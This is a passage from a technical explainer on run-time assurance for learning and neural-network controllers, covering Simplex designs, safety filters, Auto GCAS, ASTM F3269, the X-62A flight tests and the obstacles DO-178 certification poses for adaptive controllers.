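Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. If $h$ starts at zero or above, the car stops in time. In this example the certificate describes the recoverable region exactly, but no general method exists for finding such a function for a complicated plant.

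*Reachability analysis* instead computes where the plant can go. Software takes a set of starting states and encloses every possible motion from them under the fallback in a series of simple shapes. If the shapes avoid all unsafe states and eventually fall inside shapes already computed, the fallback keeps the plant safe indefinitely from any of those starting states. The enclosures have to be slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. For example, when a square turns by 45 degrees, the upright box needed to contain it is 1.41 times as wide. If the software then turns that box and encloses it in a new one, and repeats this at every step, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square after eight steps. This *wrapping effect* can make it impossible to prove that a safe fallback is safe.

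Doing part of the calculation during operation reduces the excess, because the software then only has to cover the current situation. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines a region computed offline with such a calculation. For an inverted pendulum, which a motor must keep balanced, this more than doubled the region the researchers could verify. They also ran the calculation on small embedded processors. Calculating during operation adds the risk that a result won't be ready before the next decision is due.

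Maderbacher and colleagues extend the region only when the advanced controller tries to leave it. Their software then attempts a new proof for the states beyond the boundary. If the proof succeeds, the software permanently adds those states to the region. Otherwise, it searches for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that leads from those states back into the region.

The introductory example has one variable, $x$, which must stay between −3 and 8. At each step, it either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The initial proof covers only −1 to 2. When the advanced controller proposes moving to 4, the software proves that the fallback would turn the plant around from there and extends the proven region. At 6, the original fallback would keep raising $x$ past the limit. The software finds that two "down" commands bring the plant back to 4, adds them to the fallback, and proves the result. After one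 more patch, the region reaches 8. The software applies each patch only after proving the modified fallback to the same standard as the original.

They also tried the method on simulated race cars, with a fallback that steers to the center line and stops. Computing an initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, a new proof took less than a second, and a simple check took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many new proofs, and later laps needed about 40 each. With the smallest extensions to the region, the software added to it 2,945 times in 7.5 laps and the fallback intervened 123 times. Extensions four times as large cut the additions to 803, but more attempts failed and interventions rose to 268.

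Searching for patches was much slower. Ten laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend searching in a simulator before deployment. Their proofs assume that the car can change speed instantly, so a real car would need new ones.

### Altering a command instead of switching

A *safety filter* leaves the advanced controller in charge but changes its command as little as necessary. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. For the car, the filter can require $h' \ge -\gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a number that the designer chooses. Substituting the car's motion turns this into a limit on its acceleration:

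$$\text{acceleration} \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\gamma = 2$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the two designs permit the following:

| Gap | Highest acceleration with the filter | Highest acceleration with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 56 m | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | 3 m/s² |
| 45 m | −2.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 43 m | −3.5 m/s² | −5 m/s² (fallback) |

The filter brakes more gently but starts intervening 13 m earlier. A larger $\gamma$ would delay it and make the braking more abrupt.

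*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares filters with verified fallbacks. A filter has to solve an optimization problem in every control period, and for some plants nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time. Near the boundary of the safe set, small fluctuations can cause chattering, which wears out the actuators. The optimization problem may also have no solution, for example when one constraint requires a car to brake and another forbids it because a vehicle is following too closely. A fallback with a proved recoverable region avoids such conflicts because its designers have already shown that it has a safe command in every state of that region.

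Jäger and colleagues also consider blending the commands of the advanced controller and the fallback, giving the fallback more weight as the system nears the boundary. This makes the handover smooth, but the two commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command leads straight into the tree.

### What the decision module can see

The decision module needs the obstacle's location. If a neural network supplies that location and misses a pedestrian, even a perfect braking calculation won't protect that pedestrian.

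*Perception Simplex*, an earlier design, addresses this with a second obstacle detector that uses conventional geometry on laser measurements. This detector provably finds any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + c$, where $k$ and $c$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose $k = 0.02$ and $c = 0.1$ m. An obstacle half a meter high is then guaranteed to be detected only within 20 m, so the car in the example must stay below about 13 m/s to be able to stop for it. The guarantee doesn't cover what an obstacle is or where it will move.

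In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out that the only emergency action in Perception Simplex is a full stop, which can be disruptive even when the neural network is working correctly. In their design, when a command violates a constraint, the verified layer first reports the violation to the machine-learning layer and requests a new command. If the new command passes the check, the vehicle carries on; otherwise the fallback acts. This preserves the safety proof because every command still has to pass the same check.

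Their second, more controversial change lets the verified layer use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries, for example to ignore an obstacle beside the lane. Safety standards normally prohibit verified components from relying on unverified ones. Bansal and colleagues use a diagram of the dependencies between functions to derive conditions for exceptions. Lane detection counts as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output, but both can still read the same sensor. The X-31's two air data computers were also independent in this sense, and ice in their shared probe caused errors in both.

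### Rules that involve time

The recoverable region is a set of states, but some safety rules depend on history. In another experiment by Maderbacher and colleagues, two connected water tanks must never overflow, a rule that only limits the water levels. A second rule requires the level in one tank to return to 0.3 m within 30 time units whenever it drops to 0.12 m. No set of water levels can express this second rule, because a level of 0.2 m may be fine shortly after the drop but too low 29 units after it to reach 0.3 m in time.

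Adding a clock to the state solves the problem. The region then consists of combinations of water levels and elapsed time, and the usual proof applies. When one advanced controller never added water, the fallback took over at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline. Another advanced controller always added too much, and control switched rapidly between it and the fallback with the tanks nearly full.

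This works only for rules with a deadline. If a delivery vehicle must arrive "eventually", there is no last moment when the fallback has to act, and a parked vehicle passes every collision check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checks concentrate on collisions, road boundaries and whether a maneuver is physically possible. Its own check tests whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget after following a command.

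### Handing control back, and retraining

In the original Simplex designs, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the advanced controller. Returning control automatically lets the mission continue, but if the decision module does this as soon as the check passes, the two controllers may alternate constantly.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use a stricter condition for returning control. At their simulated rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next command would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle, but the neural network regains control only when at least 0.81 m is clear. This is hysteresis, as in the previous section's supervisors. In another variant, the decision module simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if no new takeover would occur.

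Their design also retrains the network while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing commands that the rover doesn't execute. A simulation predicts where each would have led, and the learning algorithm penalizes those that would have left the recoverable region. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456 and was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which provided one update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points:

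| Updates during operation | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations that the rover actually met.

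The penalty was essential for teaching the network to avoid unrecoverable commands itself. In a separate experiment on an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks behind a filter that replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and recorded only the replacement. These networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs when tested without the filter, usually within about 15 steps. Networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands never issued one in the same tests. A filter can therefore keep a learning system safe while leaving it dependent on the filter.

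Retraining brings learning in deployment back into the system, with parameter values that nobody has tested. The set of states that the plant can enter still stays bounded, because the decision module, the fallback and the recoverable region don't change, and the safety proof never relied on the network's parameters. If the MH-96 had been the advanced controller in such a system, its gain could still have drifted, but the fallback would have taken over before the aircraft became unrecoverable, provided the recoverable region was correct and the sensors were accurate.

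The check does not protect performance. After 20,000 updates, the rover timed out more often than before and scored lower on average. The check also does not cover any harm that the designers left out of the definition of an unsafe state.

The same study includes a simulated artificial pancreas, which shows that a fallback may have little power. The fallback can only stop the insulin pump and cannot remove insulin already delivered. The recoverable region therefore has to exclude states in which blood sugar is still normal but will fall too far even with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which produced unrecoverable doses in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it produced none. They used a linear model of one patient's physiology, so a real patient who responded differently could be outside the region without the decision module detecting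 it.

### Checking a plan instead of verifying the fallback

For many plants, nobody can prove in advance that a fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof by checking one specific plan at a time.

In the car example, a plan could be "apply the proposed command for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop." The fallback supplies the braking part, and the decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. At the next step, the fallback proposes a new plan. If the new plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the rest of the stored plan.

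The system always has a safe plan, because it replaces the stored plan only with one that has passed the check, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the first step is carried out. This holds even if the advanced controller and the fallback are both wrong, but it requires a correct decision module, an accurate plant model and a safe initial plan. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues consider that initial plan much easier to provide than a fallback that works from every state.

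Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated F-16s flying toward the center of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate a collision avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks were safe but kept the aircraft farther apart than necessary, at 5,342 feet, while Black-Box Simplex allowed 1,600 feet and sent them on more direct paths.

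With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. A decision module that interferes as little as possible lets the system use almost the entire margin, so even a small error in the model could break the limit. The required separation must therefore allow for such errors. Checking plans on a single processor would also be too slow. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds, but the aircraft chose a new maneuver every two seconds. Timeouts are safe, but if they are frequent, the system mostly follows old plans.

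A safe fallback can also prevent progress. Sheikhi and colleagues simulated robots that had to cross a circle to the opposite side. The fallback moved all of them outward whenever a plan failed, even if only two were about to collide. The robots repeatedly headed back to the center, met the same conflict and retreated. In 20 trials with 12 robots, an average of only 8 percent of the robots reached their targets.

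Sheikhi and colleagues solved much of this by letting some robots follow the new plan while others followed the stored one. The decision module switches robots back to the stored plan one at a time until the combined plan passes the check, and only then uses it. Each robot gets a complete plan from one source rather than an average of two commands. The success rate rose to 99 percent with 12 robots and from zero to 59 percent with 16.

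### Several fallbacks, and a test on a real robot

A single fallback restricts the advanced controller to states from which that fallback can recover. Jäger and colleagues use two fallbacks for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from larger errors, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and returns to the path sooner. The advanced controller may continue as long as at least one of them could recover the robot.

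They computed the recoverable regions offline, separately for different ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per fallback. In operation, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and intersects only the regions for curvatures that may occur during the recovery. The resulting region is larger than one that has to work for every possible curvature. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a control period of 50 milliseconds.

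During a recovery, the decision module may switch to another fallback only if that fallback has a shorter guaranteed recovery time and the robot is in its region. The list of fallbacks is finite, so the switching must end, and no dwell time is needed. Control returns to the advanced controller once the robot is inside a smaller region around the path.

To test the design, Jäger and colleagues reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in simulations that used the same equations as the proofs. In 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. Adding the faster fallback to the slower one let the advanced controller keep control until the error averaged 0.44 m instead of 0.41 m, and reduced the mean recovery time from 2.8 to 2.5 seconds. The faster fallback alone recovered in 2.3 seconds but had to intervene at 0.39 m. Using both fallbacks therefore brought only a modest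 benefit.

The results changed once the robot no longer matched the equations, which leave out wheel slip and delays in the motors. The researchers repeated the test in a more detailed simulation and on the physical robot. They also made the decision module look further ahead, which makes it hand over earlier. The table shows the largest deviation from the path in meters, across the configurations that they tested:

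| Look-ahead | Equations used in the proofs | Detailed simulation, circular path | Physical robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one period) | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The proof requires a look-ahead of only one period, but with that setting the real robot strayed more than 11 m from a path it was supposed to stay within 1 m of. Jäger and colleagues found a sufficient look-ahead by experiment, so the physical robot's safety depends on testing as much as on proof. They propose including slip, delays and acceleration limits in the offline analysis.

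With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the physical robot stayed within the 1 m limit in all 86 interventions that used a single fallback, but exceeded it in 3 of 43 when the decision module could switch between both fallbacks. The violations happened when the module went straight to the faster fallback, whose region is smaller and leaves less room for errors in the model.

Finally, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate a human operator and let it drive the robot around an urban test track. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 m, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The tests with reversed steering are stronger evidence for the architecture, because in this test the network drove well enough that it seldom needed the fallbacks.

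## Run-time assurance in aircraft tests and service

Since 2014, F-16 pilots have flown with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which leaves the pilot in charge until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies a recovery maneuver. Engineers call this kind of protection *run-time assurance*, a category that includes the Simplex architecture. In Auto GCAS, the unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

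### A recovery at the last moment

Auto GCAS repeats a short calculation throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.
2. It compares that path with terrain heights from a stored digital map.
3. If the path would pass too close to the ground, it takes control and flies the recovery.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses the example of ground collision avoidance, in which the pilot gets control back once the aircraft's direction of travel is clear of nearby terrain. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

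In order of priority, the developers required the system to do no harm, avoid impeding the pilot, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

The second requirement rules out a simple minimum altitude. Suppose an aircraft dives at speed $V$ and angle $\gamma$, and the recovery pulls $n$ times the force of gravity. The height it loses while leveling out is

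$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right)$$

At 200 m/s and $n = 5$, the aircraft loses 134 m of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 480 m pulling out of a 60-degree dive. If it first needs one second to roll upright, the losses are about 230 m and 650 m. Triggering recovery at a fixed height of 650 m would interrupt ordinary low flying, while triggering it at 230 m would be too late in the steep dive. Predicting the recovery path lets the system delay recovery as long as each situation allows.

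In May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training maneuver, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and rolled the aircraft upright, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but doesn't date this count, so the total may have risen. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* adds that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths.

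The same kind of crash accounts for only 26 percent of F-16 losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pulling up would not prevent most of the others, such as the crash of an F-16 that had partially lost power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). The saves are still strong evidence, because they happened in ordinary service and most of these pilots would probably have died without the intervention. But a count of saves does not measure how often the system intervened unnecessarily.

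Preventing ground collisions also suits this method unusually well, because the terrain doesn't move, a map can describe it in advance, and one maneuver works in almost every case. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### A standard for bounding complex functions

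F3269, the document from the standards organization ASTM International, turns this arrangement into a general design for aircraft. The current edition, F3269-21, dates from 2021 and replaced the 2017 *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The new edition is still meant mainly for unmanned aircraft, but says it may also apply to piloted ones.

F3269 calls the unverified component the *complex function*. It may be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or a person. Around it, the designer builds four components to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires:

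- An *input manager* checks incoming data.
- A *safety monitor* decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- One or more *recovery functions* serve as fallbacks.
- A *switch* passes on the output of whichever function the monitor selects.

The input manager must reject impossible values and also compare independently measured quantities with a model of how they should behave together. That comparison might have caught the X-31's false airspeed.

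The safety monitor has two boundaries. It activates a recovery function when the aircraft crosses the inner one, the *trigger threshold*, and the whole arrangement has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. The designer has to leave enough room between them for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A wider gap makes the system safer but causes more false alarms, so F3269 recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate.

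Designers must also calculate where the protection works. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehavior, and $D_{RF_i}$ those in which recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe. The *coverage* is

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

A run-time assurance system covers the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work. For example, if a ground collision avoidance system has a terrain map of one country and a recovery that needs at least 200 knots, it covers flight over that country at 200 knots or more. The standard requires the designer to ensure that the system is used only within its coverage, so it deals with unanticipated conditions by excluding them. If damage or weather takes an aircraft outside that coverage, the system is not guaranteed to protect it.

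F3269 lets developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety case depends on the other components. It also warns against using run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well. A poorly designed complex function would constantly trigger the recovery function.

### A neural network that steers on the ground

Collins Aerospace and Boeing built a demonstration on the 2017 edition of the standard. A neural network estimated from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centerline, and the steering used that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional monitors that estimated the same distance:

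| Monitor | Method | When the selector uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's GPS velocity over time | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centerline from edges and patterns in the image | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If both others are unavailable |

Errors in the GPS and inertial estimates accumulate. Over 30 seconds, a constant velocity error of 0.02 m/s produces a position error of 0.6 m, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces one of 4.5 m because the monitor integrates acceleration twice. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS estimate whenever it has a better one, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available. However, this means a false line in the image could corrupt the GPS estimate too.

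A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data. It helped decide when to lift an intervention.

The fallback had three settings: normal, slow and halt. It used both the aircraft's current position and the point where the aircraft would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft doesn't stop on the runway unnecessarily. The developers used formal specifications to generate the software that chose the monitor and the speed, with a proof that the software matched the specifications.

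To test the arrangement, the developers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rate of unnecessary stops, so the result shows that the design can work but not how reliably. The developers also chose the defect, and it caused the kind of steering errors that the monitors measured.

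Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because conventional sensors can measure the distance from the centerline and stopping the aircraft is a simple fallback.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the team's next demonstration used a conventional planner as the fallback. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes a neural network that planned routes around another aircraft. Monitoring software predicted both aircraft's paths under the network's plan and under the conventional planner's, then selected one of the plans. The team tested different encounters, a moving patch of bad weather and a deliberately defective network.

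Separately, they examined Boeing's collision avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that can prove properties of neural networks. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned away, as intended. But it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor may keep such a fault from causing a collision, but the network would still be dangerous wherever the monitor or the backup planner didn't work.

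Boeing has since demonstrated machine-learning-based taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*).

### Learned controllers in a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified for testing flight controllers. AI agents began flying it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the X-62A has a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The Air Force left this system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning.

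Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better." He rated every test flight no riskier than normal F-16 flying. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), the limits also leave a reserve by confining experiments to an envelope inside the one the F-16 can safely fly.

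The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the automatic trips, so it doesn't show how often the AI reached a limit.

The tests needed protection beyond the pilots. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from a collision. The testers started with defensive maneuvers and moved on to these nose-to-nose passes later. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Repeating the whole safety case after each change would have been slow, and the independent trips were meant to contain the AI's mistakes.

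A safety trip ends the experiment, so researchers have also tested a gentler method on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the pilot's command $u_p$ with that of a backup maneuver $u_b$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_p + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have while flying the backup maneuver from its current state, and $\beta$ sets how sharply control shifts. The backup has a weight of 5 percent when $\beta h = 3$, 37 percent when $\beta h = 1$, and 100 percent at the boundary. This full control at the boundary is enough to prove that the aircraft model never crosses it, even though averaging two commands can be dangerous.

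The backup maneuver was a level turn of up to 180 degrees. In a level turn at bank angle $\phi$, the pilot feels $1/\cos\phi$ times normal gravity. In one test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to avoid a virtual boundary. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, and the system allowed 4 g, so the aircraft could hardly have turned more sharply without exceeding that limit.

In September 2024, the team flew 14 tests over five flights, in which a human pilot tried to break the limits. The system held the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and kept it out of forbidden airspace in others. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The system had limited the command, but the aircraft overshot it, and the simplified model did not include this overshoot. When the pilot kept pushing toward the lower altitude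 limit, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. Giving the backup more weight would reduce this, but would take more control away from the pilot.

No AI flew in these tests. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), placed a similar safety layer around a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The proof applies whether a pilot or an AI issues the commands, but it might be less accurate in practice with an AI, which could change its commands faster than a pilot can and expose more of what the proof's model omits.

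The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes later, harder tests, in which an agent trained on billions of simulated missions flew evasive maneuvers near the limits of the aircraft's permitted envelope. New monitoring software measured how closely the agent's behavior in the air matched its behavior in simulation. Unlike an altitude limit, such a monitor can show that evidence from before the flight no longer applies, even while the aircraft is still safe.

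A second program began flying F-16s with an autonomy kit in 2026, with a person supervising the AI (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). The X-62A used infrared sensor data to guide itself into intercept positions against a real T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Limits on altitude, g-force and airspace can protect the aircraft during such an intercept, but an AI could stay within all of them and still choose the wrong target.

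## What regulators accept as certified

The X-62A's testers could fly an unproven AI because a safety pilot on board could disconnect it. Before an airliner carries passengers, a civil regulator has to decide whether its software is safe. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, safety assurance assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behavior before operation.

### Fixed requirements and predictable tests

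US regulations mostly state what an aircraft must do and leave the method to the designer. One rule for large aircraft, for example, requires quick swings of the nose to die out rapidly. For software, designers follow an industry standard called DO-178. The FAA would accept other methods, but Jacklin points out that nobody has defined any, so the industry generally treats the standard as a requirement.

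Safety engineers first classify each function by the consequences of its failure. There are five classes, from catastrophic to no effect on safety, and the class determines how much evidence the developer must produce. For the middle class, tests must run every statement in the program. For software whose failure would be catastrophic, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

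This evidence concerns how developers built and checked the software, because the required failure rates are too low to measure directly. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want a rate below one in a billion. Showing a rate of one failure per billion flight hours with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

Developers also have to write requirements that let them predict the result of each test. Suppose a table stores a gain of 1 at 100 meters per second and 0.25 at 200, and the program is required to interpolate linearly between them. At 150 meters per second, the program must return 0.625, so a result of 0.7 would show that the code is wrong.

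A program can pass this test and still be a poor controller. If the gain should fall with the square of the speed, the right value at 150 meters per second is 0.44, so the program's gain is about 40 percent too high. Jacklin calls incomplete or poorly defined requirements the most common reason software fails its final tests. Checking code against requirements does not reveal errors in the requirements, so engineers also check the requirements by analysis, simulation and flight test.

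### Why learned gains are hard to test

Wilkinson and colleagues examined how far a learning controller could meet DO-178. They excluded gain-scheduled controllers and controllers that finish learning before deployment. Their example was a flight controller that estimates new parameters in flight and starts using them when a pilot or a health-monitoring system signals a failure.

Working through the standard's objectives, Wilkinson and colleagues met the two problems from the first section, infinitely many parameter values and no known correct output, at several stages:

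| What developers must provide | Stored gains | Learned gains |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that describe all behavior | The table is part of the requirements | Behavior depends on what the controller has encountered |
| An expected result for each test | Testers calculate it from the stored gain | Testers first need to know the learned gain |
| Tests that exercise the whole program | Tests can run every statement and check every entry | Tests can run every statement and leave most learned values untried |
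| Limits on memory and computing time | The calculation stays the same | The worst case may depend on the learned values |

The drifting controller from the second section shows the problem with testing against expected results. After about 9 seconds of learning, a steady push of 1 unit leaves an error of roughly 0.33. After 333 seconds, the same push leaves an error of 0.1. The software is the same in both cases, so a test that expects 0.1 passes or fails depending on what happened before the test.

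An interpolating schedule and a learning controller can both produce infinitely many gains, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. The schedule ties each gain to an airspeed. Testers who set the airspeed therefore know the gain, and tests at ten speeds sample the whole schedule. In a learning controller, any permitted gain can occur at any speed. Testing ten values of one gain at each of the ten speeds then requires 100 combinations, and testing ten values of each of 20 learned weights requires $10^{21}$.

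Wilkinson and colleagues note that their learning controller is also fully predictable once testers specify its starting state, including the learned values. Testers could load those values before each test, but they would still have to decide which ones to try. The researchers wanted two techniques that were not known in 2016: a way to group learned values that produce similar behavior, so that one test could represent each group, and a measure of how much of the range the tests had covered.

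Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on mathematical proof, which can cover infinitely many values at once, as the common Lyapunov function did for changing flight conditions. Designers would confine the parameters to a range in which they have proved the controller stable, monitor the proof's assumptions during flight, and define what happens if one fails. Wilkinson and colleagues expect this approach to fit within the existing regulatory framework, but they did not finish analyzing the standard's objectives, and they recommended a demonstration on a real system. Their argument shows that testing alone cannot certify a learning controller, but it leaves open whether proof and monitoring could.

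### Jacklin's gaps and the problem of damage

Jacklin had gone through an earlier edition, DO-178B, in 2008 and listed 25 topics that its guidelines cover. Only six were harder for learning controllers, including performance requirements, verification plans and test cases. Most of the gaps Jacklin describes come from these six:

- **Performance measures.** Gain and phase margins describe a controller with constant gains, so they lose their meaning while the gains are changing.
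- **Speed of learning.** A Lyapunov proof can show that a controller eventually settles, but not that it settles before the aircraft is lost. The proof also needs a model of the aircraft, which damage makes wrong.
- **Order of work.** Developers are supposed to define their tests before they write the code, but they usually find workable learning rates by trial and error.
- **Redundancy.** Safety-critical systems often run two different programs and compare their outputs. Two learning programs can reach the same result by different routes, so a disagreement along the way need not mean that either has failed.

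Some developers argued that learning software could satisfy every guideline with existing methods. Jacklin agrees that they could produce all the required documents, but DO-178B provides no measure of whether a plan is adequate. The FAA and its designated engineers judge adequacy, and they had no approved learning controller for comparison. This is partly a problem of precedent, which a first approval would ease, but the missing performance measures and the slow learning would remain.

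Gain scheduling avoids these gaps, but Jacklin's objection that nobody can list every case applies to both damage and *upsets*, in which an aircraft ends up in an abnormal attitude. The objection is weaker for upsets because the aircraft has not changed, so a single mode can cover a wide range of them. Jacklin describes an autopilot with a button that levels the wings and can recover an aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. Its makers also got it approved more easily because they certified it as a tool for the pilot, not as an automatic adaptive controller.

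Damage changes the aircraft being controlled, which invalidates the evidence for the stored gains. A finite list of gains could still cover a defined range of damage. But in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, Rushby considers it almost impossible to define a useful range. For example, any part of a control surface may break, and the broken part may come off cleanly or keep flapping. Rushby concludes that certifiers may as well assume an undamaged aircraft.

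### Can anyone certify the switch?

Rushby considers two designs for handling damage to an aircraft. In one, a conventional controller flies the intact aircraft and a learning controller takes over after damage. In the other, the learning controller flies all the time, but engineers certify it only for the intact aircraft. Rushby thinks nobody could certify an automatic switch for the first design and that pilots would never use a manual one. The X-31 accident gives some support to the claim about pilots, since its pilot never pressed the button for the mode that could have saved the aircraft.

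Yet Rushby accepts that certifiers more or less know how to approve a Simplex architecture, which also switches automatically. The slides give little argument for these views, but the direction of the switch can explain the difference. A Simplex decision module switches from an unverified controller to a verified one, so a false alarm on an intact aircraft reduces performance. A damage detector would switch the other way, so a false alarm would put a healthy aircraft under an unverified controller.

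Let $f$ be the number of false alarms per flight hour and $c$ the chance that the learning controller then loses a healthy aircraft. The switch adds a risk of

$$f \times c$$

per hour. If $c$ is 1 percent and the added risk must stay below one in a billion, the detector may raise at most one false alarm in 10 million hours. Showing this by testing would take about 30 million hours without a false alarm. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need ten years, and the regulator has to decide before those flights begin.

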